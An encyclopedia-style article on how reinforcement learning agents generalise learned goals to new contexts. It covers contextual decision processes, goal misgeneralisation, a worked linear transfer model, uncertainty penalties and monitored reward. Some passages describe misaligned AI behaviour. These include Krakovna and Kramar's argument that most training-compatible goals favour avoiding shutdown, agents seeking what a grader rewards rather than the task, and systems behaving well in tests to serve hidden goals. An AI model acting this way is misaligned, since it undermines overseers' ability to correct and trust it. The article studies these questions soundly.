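# Context-dependent goal generalisation in reinforcement learning agents

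## What it means for a learned goal to depend on context

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent trains in particular settings, such as certain game levels or kinds of conversation, and people then use it in different ones. Goal generalisation refers to what the agent pursues in these new settings as a result of its training. It depends on context when what the agent pursues changes with features of the situation other than the rewarded thing itself, such as the colour of the walls or the wording of a request.

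Two agents that perform identically in training can differ in how much their goals depend on context. One might pursue the same goal in every setting, while the other has learned something more like a habit, which weakens in settings unlike those it trained in. Developers can't test an agent in every setting where it will be used, so it would be useful to know in advance which kind of agent a given course of training will produce.

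### How reinforcement learning works

At each step the agent receives an observation (the pixels of a game screen, say, or the text of a request), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to action probabilities, where π(a|o) is the probability of action a given observation o. In most current systems a neural network computes these probabilities using parameters, or weights, which can number in the billions. During training, the agent acts many thousands of times, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters along the way so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The agent has to find rewarded actions by trial and error, whereas in supervised learning it would be shown the right answers.

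Once training ends, the parameters usually stay fixed. According to *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026), most agents built on large language models run with frozen parameters because updating them takes a great deal of data and computing. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) add in *Learning on the Job* that every update risks erasing old skills and requires a new safety evaluation.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. Tablan and his co-authors, whose company makes memory systems for agents, gave two frozen language models a searchable store of written lessons from earlier attempts at a simulated banking job. With lessons drawn from corrections, one of the models, Mistral Large, succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without the store, although only the text it read before acting had changed. Such a memory is best treated as part of what the agent observes,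 and so as another thing that can differ between training and use.

### Training contexts and new ones

The standard mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R gives the reward for each step, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training aims to produce a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, one run from start to finish.

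A single process of this kind has no place for the idea of a new setting. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, made one by adding a set C of contexts. They had in mind a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. Each context c in C has a process of its own:

M(c) = (S, A, Rᶜ, Tᶜ, pᶜ)

All contexts share the same states and actions, but the rewards, dynamics and starting conditions may vary with the context c. The context stays fixed during an episode and may change between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a video game that generates each level at random. An agent that copes with a new position on a familiar level has generalised across states, while one that copes with a new level has generalised across contexts.

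Training samples only some of C. In Procgen, a benchmark made of such games, the usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. If C_train and C_test are the two sets of contexts, and J(π, C′) is the expected return of policy π over the contexts in C′, then the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

Large positive gaps are common. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute them to overfitting. When there are few training environments, the policy that maximises average return on them typically does much worse on unseen ones. But a small gap does not prove that an agent performs well, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The gap is also limited as a measure for studying goals,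 because it shows that return has fallen but not why.

Contexts also differ in what they change. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) distinguishes parameters that influence the dynamics, such as friction or mass, from parameters that specify a different task by modifying the reward. When friction changes, the agent should keep the same goal and adjust how it pursues it, whereas a change in the reward requires a different goal. Other changes affect only appearances, and an agent could safely ignore these if it had some way to recognise them.

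An agent often has no way to know whether its goal should depend on context, and ignoring context can reduce its reward. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy case with one state, two possible contexts (0 and 1) and two possible actions (0 and 1), where the reward is 1 if action and context differ and 0 if they match. A policy that observes the context can earn the reward every time, while one that does not can average at most half the reward if the two contexts are equally common. Conditionalisation, which means learning a behaviour so that it appears mainly when certain features of the training context are present, is therefore not a defect in itself, and many tasks require it. The difficulty arises when training gave no evidence about whether the behaviour should depend on those features.

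### The coin and the rooms

Suppose an agent learns to move around rooms on a screen, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training room, the walls are green and the coin happens to lie against the right-hand wall. After training, someone places the agent in a room with red walls and a coin in the middle of the floor. Doors, obstacles and controls work as before, and the designers still want the agent to reach the coin.

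In the notation above, C contains green rooms and red rooms, and C_train contains only green ones. Any two policies that act identically on every observation a green room can produce earn equal training returns, whatever they would do in a red room, so the reward provides no basis for choosing between them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the same situation for learning systems in general, where two parameter settings perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial parameter values, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a request for better generalisation is underspecified without further assumptions.

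Four things could happen in the red room.

In a red room, the agent may seek the coin as before. It may also seek the coin less, sometimes walking past it or giving it up for a small convenience it would have ignored in a green room. Or it may seek something else that went with the coin in training, here the right-hand wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports similar behaviour in a platform game. This is called goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations outside training. Finally, the agent may lose its competence and get stuck in a corner because the red pixels disrupt whatever the network uses to navigate. Shah and colleagues produced this sort of failure by turning an agent's view upside down.

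Whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or lost competence affects how to fix the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with an internal model of the world, improving that model would probably reduce incompetence but could make goal misgeneralisation worse, since the agent would plan more capably towards the wrong goal.

One way to tell the outcomes apart is to count where the agent goes first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran each of their agents for 100 episodes with each pair of objects, and recorded how often it reached one object first, how often the other, and how often time ran out with neither reached. Applied to 100 episodes in red rooms, the method might give counts like these, which are invented for illustration:

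| Outcome in the red room | Coin first | Right-hand wall first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin as before | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Seeks the coin less | 55 | 8 | 37 |
| Seeks what went with the coin | 6 | 91 | 3 |
| Loses its competence | 7 | 9 | 84 |

Real results are unlikely to be this clear-cut. Shah and colleagues trained one agent whose behaviour in new conditions fell between the intended goal and the fully misgeneralised one. The entry "Neither" is also ambiguous, because it covers both an agent that could reach the coin but does not try and one that can no longer navigate.

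### Why "goal" describes behaviour

A goal here is what an agent's choices across situations show it to be pursuing. Shah and colleagues give a testable version of this definition: behaviour in a setting is consistent with the goal of performing task X if the agent, as it stands, performs X well there. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as though it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts what it will do. Under their definition, the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals can also fit the same behaviour, as "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" both do perfectly in the green rooms.

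Almost any movement is consistent with some goal if one is free to invent it, so a definition like this needs a guard against over-reading. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On the first, the agent was pursuing some reward function R. On the second it was a "device", a plain rule that optimises nothing. Each explanation gets a probability:

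p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ|R) η(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ|d) η(d), summed over candidate devices d

Here η is the prior weight on each candidate. If p_agt exceeds p_dev on average in the new environment, the policy counts as goal-directed there, and if its return is also low, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. The most likely goal is the R that maximises p_agt(τ|R) η(R), which is proportional to the probability of R given τ. A direct walk to a coin in the middle of the floor favours "coin" over "wall", and aimless circling favours a device. The result depends on which candidates the researcher included.

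Whether a learned goal counts as context-dependent also depends on how it is described. An agent that takes coins in green rooms and ignores them in red ones could be described as having a context-dependent goal (coins) or a general one (coins in green rooms). Its behaviour can't show which description is right. By convention, researchers usually name the goal after the rewarded thing, treat everything else as context, and ask whether the agent pursues the goal differently when the context changes.

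The behavioural approach lets one definition apply to a small maze network, a language model, a rat and a person, but some researchers think it is not enough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no established way to attribute goals to such systems, and that an observer may mistake a consistent lack of ability for a lack of interest. A system with unintended goals might also behave well in tests because doing so serves those goals. The paper therefore recommends examining a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

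### What would count as evidence

The red room in the example changed both the wall colour and the coin's position, so if the agent walks past the coin to the right-hand wall, the colour may not be the cause. A fair test needs all four combinations of wall colour (green or red) and coin position (usual or moved). If the agent takes the moved coin in green rooms but ignores it in red ones, it is responding to colour. If it ignores the moved coin in both, the coin was never its goal, at least by the definition above.

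The new context should also be no harder than the old one. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal square in a grid written out as text. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped start with goal, none of which changes the difficulty, and found no statistically significant change in performance. When they left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it, although wrong moves were rare. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it in about 67% of runs. Success fell from 75.5% without the key to 71.4% with it, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size in a hundred or so pairs of runs. The agent was therefore robust to transformations of the grid but sensitive to an added object, and a claim that its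 goal is general can only cover the contexts someone has tried.

A weakened goal is easy to miss when nothing competes with it. An agent alone with a coin in an empty red room may well collect the coin even if its goal is half as strong there. The test is more sensitive when the agent must give something up to reach the coin, or when a rival object is present. Choices between rival objects also show whether the agent has a stable ranking. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the chance of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores on some pairs of objects and used them to predict choices between the remaining pairs. They predicted the more frequent choice correctly for about 90% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence of orderly preferences outside training, but it concerns new objects in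 familiar mazes. An agent could rank objects consistently in green rooms and have a different ranking, or none, in red rooms.

An agent may also seek the coin less because it no longer recognises it, which looks the same to an observer as indifference. Two further tests could help distinguish them. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to perform well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Applying this test would at least show whether the agent still had the skill after the move to red. The second test uses a probe, a small model that researchers train to read information out of a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the grid, including approximate cues to the goal's location. If a probe could still locate the coin from the network's activity while the agent walked past it, failure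 to see the coin would be a poor explanation. Even then, the policy might not use that information.

### The questions that follow

The largest question is what determines transfer, the effect that training in one context has on behaviour in another. Transfer presumably depends on how similar the contexts are, how varied the training is, and how salient particular features are, meaning how readily the agent learns from them. Researchers also disagree about what an agent acquires from training. According to shard theory, it acquires many drives, which are triggered by particular situations.

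A narrower question is whether agents discount unfamiliar rewards, meaning that they pursue a reward less because its setting is new. An agent that seeks the coin less in a red room would be an example, provided it can still recognise and reach the coin. This sense of "discount" is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which gives less weight to later rewards.

People also learn what is worth having in one context and then act in another. Psychologists have studied how far such learning carries over in people and animals, and machine learning researchers already use some of their theory. Brown and Young, for example, took inspiration from a model of associative learning to predict what their agents would pursue. Whether human and animal learning is similar enough to support predictions about artificial agents is a separate question, and the answer may differ between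 a maze network and a language model.

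## How a reward in one setting changes behaviour in another

An agent that has earned rewards only in green rooms will still act when it enters a red one. Those rewards don't determine how it acts there, but the same parameters produce its behaviour in both kinds of room, so changing them to suit green rooms also changes what it does in red ones.

### What the training reward leaves open

Reinforcement learning has some guarantees of optimal behaviour, but they assume that the agent visits every state. Q-learning, for example, is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Its estimates converge on the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. An agent trained only in green rooms never tries any action in a red one. If it kept a table with a separate row for every state, training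 would leave the rows for red rooms unchanged.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) describes what training leaves undetermined in terms of goals. It treats a goal as a reward vector θ, which assigns a number to every state, and divides the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every θ under which the trained agent's action in each visited state has the highest expected reward. For the coin agent, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall".

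The set of compatible goals is large because a goal only has to fit the visited states. Krakovna and Kramar argue that shuffling the rewards any compatible goal assigns to unvisited states produces another compatible goal. This works for the green and red rooms, since the agent cannot walk from one to the other during an episode. The argument is weaker when the agent could have reached the unvisited states during training. A large enough reward there would make a detour worthwhile, so the agent's training behaviour would no longer be optimal for that goal.

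Predicting behaviour in a new situation therefore requires a further assumption about which compatible goal the agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of them. They apply this to a new state in which the agent can shut down or carry on. If shutting down is optimal for some compatible goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could revisit indefinitely gives another compatible goal, because neither state occurred in training. Under the new goal, carrying on is better because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, provided it gives enough weight to later rewards. If several states allow such a swap, most of the goals produced by reshuffling rewards in this way favour carrying on.

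This argument relies heavily on the assumption that training chooses a goal at random from the set, which the paper presents as a simplification. Under that assumption, what an agent pursued in red rooms would have little to do with what it pursued in green ones. Real agents are more predictable. Brown and Young, for instance, found that their agents tended to pursue new objects that shared features with the training goal, so inductive biases evidently narrow the choice.

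### Not knowing which environment this is

Too few training contexts also leave an agent uncertain about how the environment works. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would have been the better strategy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

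Their formal version starts from the training evidence D and a probability P(M|D) for each environment M that might be the true one. For an agent in a new context, it is as if someone drew M from this distribution at the start of the episode and did not reveal the result. A decision process with a hidden component is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP because limited knowledge is what hides M. If the prior probabilities are right, the expected return of a policy π after training is its average return over the possible environments:

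J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

None of this requires the agent to represent its uncertainty, which consists of whatever the evidence leaves unsettled. A policy can still allow for that uncertainty, but standard algorithms often produce policies that do so badly. Ghosh and colleagues set up a game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. They trained an agent with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. On a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. An agent that tried the labels in order from most to least likely did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

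If the agent has no memory of its earlier guesses, the best policy is to choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being right. If one label is 90% likely to be right and the other 10%, the agent should choose them 75% and 25% of the time. The agent should act decisively in familiar contexts and hedge in unfamiliar ones, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable substitute.

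Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, LEEP, on four Procgen games. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each one for departing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline, although four policies only crudely represent all the environments the agent might be in.

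The zookeeper is uncertain only about the best way to reach a known goal, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about rewards. Evidence from green rooms fits both an environment that rewards collecting coins everywhere and one that rewards only reaching the right-hand wall. In a red room, a policy that allowed for both possibilities might collect the coin on its way to the wall. Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn such a policy, because in green rooms it can earn the whole reward by going to a single destination.

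### How one update reaches another room

A very simple policy is enough to show how behaviour transfers. Suppose the agent sees a coin and either approaches it or stays away. A list of numbers x describes the features of the situation, and a list of weights w holds what the agent has learned. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives z = w·x, and the probability of approaching is

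σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is 0.5 when z is 0 and nears 1 as z grows. If approaching earns a reward r and staying away earns nothing, the expected reward is J = r σ(z). Policy-gradient algorithms move the weights in the direction that increases J fastest. The slope of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and z changes with each weight in proportion to the matching feature, so a step of size α changes the weights by

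Δw = α r σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) x

A second situation has features x′ and uses the same weights, so its own score is z′ = w·x′. The step taken in the first situation therefore changes it by

Δz′ = α r σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) (x·x′)

The last term, x·x′, measures the overlap between the two situations. If they share no features, it is zero and nothing transfers, as with the table that has a row for each state. If they share some, rewarding approach in one makes approach more likely in the other, and punishing it (negative r) makes approach less likely. Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, uses an update of the same form. The Rescorla-Wagner rule from psychology also lets situations with shared features affect one another.

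In the coin example, the coin and each room colour have their own feature, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. All weights start at zero, so the untrained agent approaches half the time. In a green room the coin and green features are both 1, so their weights grow at the same rate. When training has raised the score z to 4, each weight is 2 and the agent approaches with probability 0.98. In a red room the coin still contributes 2 but the weight for red is still zero, so the score is 2 and the agent approaches with probability 0.88.

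Other kinds of training give different results for a colour the agent has never seen. In each case below, training stops when z reaches 4 in the rewarded rooms:

| Training | z in a room of a new colour | Probability of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Green rewarded | 2 | 0.88 |
| Green rewarded, colour three times as strong | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Two colours rewarded | 2.67 | 0.94 |
| Ten colours rewarded | 3.64 | 0.97 |
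| Green rewarded, red equally punished | 0 | 0.50 |

The probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.88, but the score halves. If the room also contains a rival object that scores 3 in rooms of either colour, and the choice depends on the difference between the two scores, the agent picks the coin 73% of the time in green rooms and 27% of the time in red ones. The probabilities also depend on when training stops. Training until z = 8 in green rooms would give z = 4 in red ones, and so a probability of 0.98 there, although the score would still be half that in green rooms.

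### Salience, variety and contrast

In the second row of the table, the colour feature has the value 3 instead of 1, as it might if the colour filled the screen and the coin covered only a few pixels. A feature's strength counts twice because it speeds up the growth of the feature's weight and then multiplies that weight when the agent acts. Colour therefore accounts for nine-tenths of the score in green rooms, leaving 0.4 for the coin. If the coin were the stronger feature by the same margin, the score in a red room would be 3.6, so hardly any of it would be lost. The reward is the same in both cases, so a designer who looked only at training performance could not tell them apart.

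Variety helps because the coin is present in every training room, while each colour is present in only some. With n colours in equal proportion, the coin's weight grows n times as fast as any one colour's, and a room of a new colour gets a score of 4n/(n + 1). The first few colours add the most. Going from one colour to two raises the score by 0.67, while all the colours after the tenth can add only 0.36 in total. More variety is needed when the context is more salient. If colour is three times as strong as the coin, the score becomes 4n/(n + 9), and it takes nine colours to reach the score of 2 that one colour gave before.

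Training in varied contexts strengthens whatever those contexts share, which may not be what the designers intended. Suppose the coin always lies against the right-hand wall, and add a feature for being next to that wall. The coin and wall features gain weight together. A coin in the middle of a room of a new colour gets 4n/(2n + 1), which never exceeds 2 however many colours the agent trains on. The designers would have to move the coin away from the wall in some training rooms to separate the two features.

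The post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of training on many environments at once. In the model, an agent can succeed in each environment through a local skill or through reward-seeking, a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and acting on it. Progress in one environment carries over to others depending on how similar they are. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking can win from a lower starting probability. This result assumes that reward-seeking begins with an advantage in skill, on average, and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help an agent that does think about it, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework, intended to measure the training pressures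 that make a given trait more common.

Contrast between contexts has the opposite effect to variety. If approaching the coin earns a reward in green rooms and an equal punishment in red ones, the updates to the coin's weight cancel out. Green ends with a weight of 4, red with −4 and the coin with 0. The agent behaves correctly in both kinds of room, but it relies only on colour, which is a pure form of conditionalisation. In a blue room, its probability of approaching the coin is 0.5, the same as before training.

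For contrast to work, the two actions must differ in reward. If approaching a coin in a red room earned nothing and was no worse than staying away, r would be zero and the weights would not change. The agent would keep approaching worthless coins with a probability of 0.88. A small penalty for movement would correct this over time. Brown and Young's mazes have a penalty of 0.1 for every step that does not reach the goal.

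### What the linear case omits

The agent above has fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its own. Training in green rooms can change how the network represents red ones, and so change the overlap between them. That overlap doesn't have to match what a person would notice. In the coin example, two rooms could look quite different and still have a high x·x′, or look similar and have a low one. *TRON* (2026), which describes 520 environments for training models in visual reasoning, reports that training on a single type of task transferred better to tasks that needed the same capability than to tasks in the same visual format. It therefore proposes covering as many capabilities as possible, so that an unseen task probably relies on one that training included.

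A sum of separate features also cannot express combinations. For example, an agent might need to approach coins but not keys in green rooms, and keys but not coins in red ones. A linear policy can't represent this. Its scores for coin-in-green and key-in-red have the same total as its scores for coin-in-red and key-in-green, because both pairs contain the same four features, so the first two scores can't both be positive while the other two are both negative. A network can solve this by forming a feature for "coin in a green room", but such features reduce transfer. If the policy in the worked example had one from the start, training in green rooms would spread the score over three weights instead of two. The coin's share in a red room would fall from 2 to 1.33, and the agent would approach with a probability of 0.79.

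Starting from zero weights is another simplification. The factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is 0.25 when z is 0 and the agent approaches half the time, but 0.018 when z is −4, so an action that the agent rarely takes gains strength about 14 times more slowly at first. Language models start reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training, and the habits they already show often are better placed to grow. Geodesic, a research group that studies the state of models just before reinforcement learning, refers to "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

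Finally, approaching a coin takes one decision here, but a real agent has to make a long series of them. Such an agent may still give a high score to the coin in red rooms but fail to find its way to the coin.

### Policies that observe the context and policies that do not

Designers can avoid some of these effects by choosing what the policy observes. Biedenkapp distinguishes context-oblivious policies, which choose an action from the state alone, from context-aware policies, which also receive the context. If the coin agent's designers converted its screen to shades of grey in which green and red looked the same, the coin's weight would rise to 4, and the agent would approach in red rooms with the full probability of 0.98. But, like the context-oblivious policy in Biedenkapp's toy case, the agent could no longer learn to approach in green rooms and stay away in red ones.

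A context-blind policy learns what works on average across its training contexts, so its performance depends on whether one behaviour suits them all. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues call contexts overlapping when a single blind policy can perform well in all of them, as it often can when only mass or gravity varies. In non-overlapping contexts, every blind policy without memory must do worse than is possible in at least one context. Their main example is a machine whose controls sometimes work in reverse, where averaging "push left" and "push right" works in neither context.

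An agent that isn't told its context can often still detect part of it, for example by seeing the colour of the walls or by inferring from its last few moves that the controls are reversed. Benad and colleagues built an agent that infers its context from recent experience. One network learns to predict what each action will do, and uses that experience to adjust some of the policy's weights. Because the context changes the weights, the policy can represent combinations that a linear sum cannot. In contexts held out from training, its average performance was 58.1% better than that of a policy that was trained on the same range of contexts but received no context information, and 11.5% better than that of a policy that received the true context as an extra input. These tests changed how actions worked but kept the reward the same, so they measured whether the agent could still do the task,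 not which goal it pursued.

Giving a policy the context can also make it generalise worse. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) compared policies that observed the context with policies that didn't on three simulated control tasks, averaging scores over familiar and unfamiliar contexts. When the context stayed fixed within each training episode, observing it made little difference on a pole-balancing task (429 with the context, 410 without). On a two-legged walking task, the scores were 31 with the context and 92 without it. On a car-racing task, they were −86 with it and 104 without it, although the results without it varied widely between the five runs.

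For the walker, Mráz and Biedenkapp suspect overfitting. The context was the position of a load on the walker's body, and training used only three positions. A policy that observes the position directly can learn a separate response to each one, much as the coin agent can put weight on green. When they varied the load's position during each training episode, the score rose from 31 to 151 with the best schedule they tried. With the same approach, the racing policy that observed its context still scored −35, while the best policy that did not observe it scored 592.

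## Whether agents discount rewards in unfamiliar settings

After training in green rooms, the coin agent in the worked example had a 0.98 probability of approaching a coin in a green room and a 0.88 probability in a red one. The agent never estimated a coin's value in any room, though its lower probability in red rooms could be described as discounting.

An agent might pursue a reward less in a new setting for three reasons. Its learned tendency to act may be weaker there, as with the coin agent. It may estimate that the action is worth less, if it makes such estimates at all. Or it may predict that the new setting gives no reward, although it would pursue the reward as strongly as ever if it expected to receive it.

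An agent that values a reward less in an unfamiliar setting and an agent that doubts the reward is available there can make the same choices at first, then choose differently as evidence arrives. Suppose one agent estimates that a coin in a red room is worth 0.5. Another estimates that a coin is worth 1 wherever coins give reward, but that there is only an even chance that they do so in red rooms. Both expect 0.5. Each then collects a coin in a red room and receives 1. The second agent now expects 1 from the next coin. The first, if it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, expects 0.55. A fixed policy without memory behaves as before.

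### How the answer depends on the algorithm

What an agent computes when it acts limits which kinds of discounting are possible.

| Type of agent | What it chooses by | Effect of an unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy that never sees reward | Learned action probabilities | The tendency may weaken or carry over |
| Q-learning | Estimated long-run reward | The estimate may be too low or too high |
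| Offline learning with a penalty | Estimate minus uncertainty | Makes the option less attractive |
| Learning with an exploration bonus | Estimate plus uncertainty | Makes the option more attractive |
| Planning with a learned reward model | Predicted reward of each plan | Depends on what the model predicts there |
| Adaptation within an episode | Rewards received so far | Depends on early results and on past tasks |

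A policy trained with PPO or a similar method chooses actions using only its observations. The training algorithm used rewards to adjust the policy's parameters, but the policy never received them as input. Removing all rewards after training would therefore not change the agent's behaviour, and a lower probability of approaching a coin is simply a weaker tendency to approach it. A large network might still predict reward internally if this helped it choose actions, but the algorithm doesn't require it to.

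In Q-learning with a neural network, the network produces an estimate of future reward for any input, however unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images and texts became less like the training data, networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant, which was close to the best single prediction possible without using the input. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determine the output.

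In one experiment, an agent could name the object in a picture or abstain. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common kinds of object, the average reward for giving any particular answer is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the pictures became noisier, a network trained to predict rewards made predictions closer to this average for each answer, so it abstained more often. A network trained only to classify pictures almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, so their behaviour there did not reveal the difference.

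Estimates that drift towards the training average can rise as well as fall. If approaching the object in a room earned 1 half the time in training and nothing otherwise, the estimate for a very strange room would move towards 0.5, so the agent would undervalue a real coin and overvalue a worthless object. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift, such as images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and left Q-learning and policy gradients for later work. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that some networks instead extend their last linear trend, so their outputs keep growing as inputs move further from the training data. An agent using such a network could give an unfamiliar option an enormous value.

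Q-learning also tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two untried actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher estimate is 7 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, which averages 6. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the underlying problem extrapolation error and traces it partly to actions missing from the data. An agent that is still learning by trial and error can correct the mistake by trying the action, but this isn't possible for an offline agent, which learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, or for an agent whose parameters are frozen after training.

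### Bonuses and penalties for uncertainty

Designers can also build in a response to unfamiliarity. Suppose a familiar option is worth 7, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 4. An agent that ignores uncertainty chooses the unfamiliar option. An agent that adds the uncertainty as a bonus scores that option at 14 and also chooses it. An agent that subtracts the uncertainty as a penalty scores it at 6 and chooses the familiar option. To change the choice, the penalty must exceed 3, which is three-quarters of the uncertainty.

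*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) proposes subtracting from the reward the kind of bonus that exploration methods add. This bonus is often proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. If the bonus is 4 after one try, it falls to 2 after four tries and 1 after sixteen, so the agent's preference for unfamiliar options fades as it tries them. Subtracting the bonus instead keeps an offline agent close to its recorded data, and this penalty does not shrink because the data are fixed.

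Where the penalty enters the calculation matters. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would do almost nothing, because every recorded action is familiar. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore applied it to the actions the agent might take next, as in this target for a Q-learning estimate:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

Here r is the recorded reward, γ is the weight on later rewards, b is the penalty, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′ in the next state s′. In the experiments, b came from a network trained to reconstruct recorded states and actions. This network makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The resulting agent was competitive with the best offline methods of the time on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Another common measure of novelty worked poorly because it did not distinguish recorded actions from unrecorded ones well enough.

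A penalty for unfamiliarity does not necessarily stop an agent from seeking coins in a red room. If every action there is equally unfamiliar, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The penalty matters more when the agent can choose between a door to a green room and a door to a red one.

### When the agent cannot see its rewards

An agent that plans with a learned reward model relies on the model's predictions in states where it hasn't been shown the reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested such predictions in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, although their agent used them to train a Q-network rather than to plan. In a monitored Markov decision process, a second process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees the true reward or a blank at each step. Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's return.

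The agent was a simulated robot watering eight plants in a 10 by 10 room. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one version, it could see its rewards only by giving up 0.2 per step. An agent with a reward model soon learned enough to stop doing this. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zeros kept giving up 0.2 at every step, because watering otherwise appeared to earn nothing.

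In another version, the agent saw rewards only in the left half of the room. It also moved around the right half during training, and its Q-network received a signal saying whether the monitor was on, so it could have learned to behave differently in each half. The agent with a reward model watered plants about equally well in both halves, and the model's squared error in the unmonitored half was 1.004 times its error in the monitored half. The agent that treated missing rewards as zeros watered only the monitored plants. A third agent, which discarded every step with a missing reward, watered some plants in the right half but avoided those near the walls. The true rewards were the same for all three agents, so the discounting came from how each algorithm handled missing rewards.

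The reward model succeeded because plants on the right, the unmonitored half, were worth watering, but the evidence from the left would have been identical if they weren't. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this by adding cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The agent with the reward model watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though the two looked different in its observations. The agent that treated blanks as zeros left the cacti alone, but it also neglected the plants there. The reported ratio of errors was about two billion, but this is a poor measure of the size of the mistake because the error on monitored plants was almost zero.

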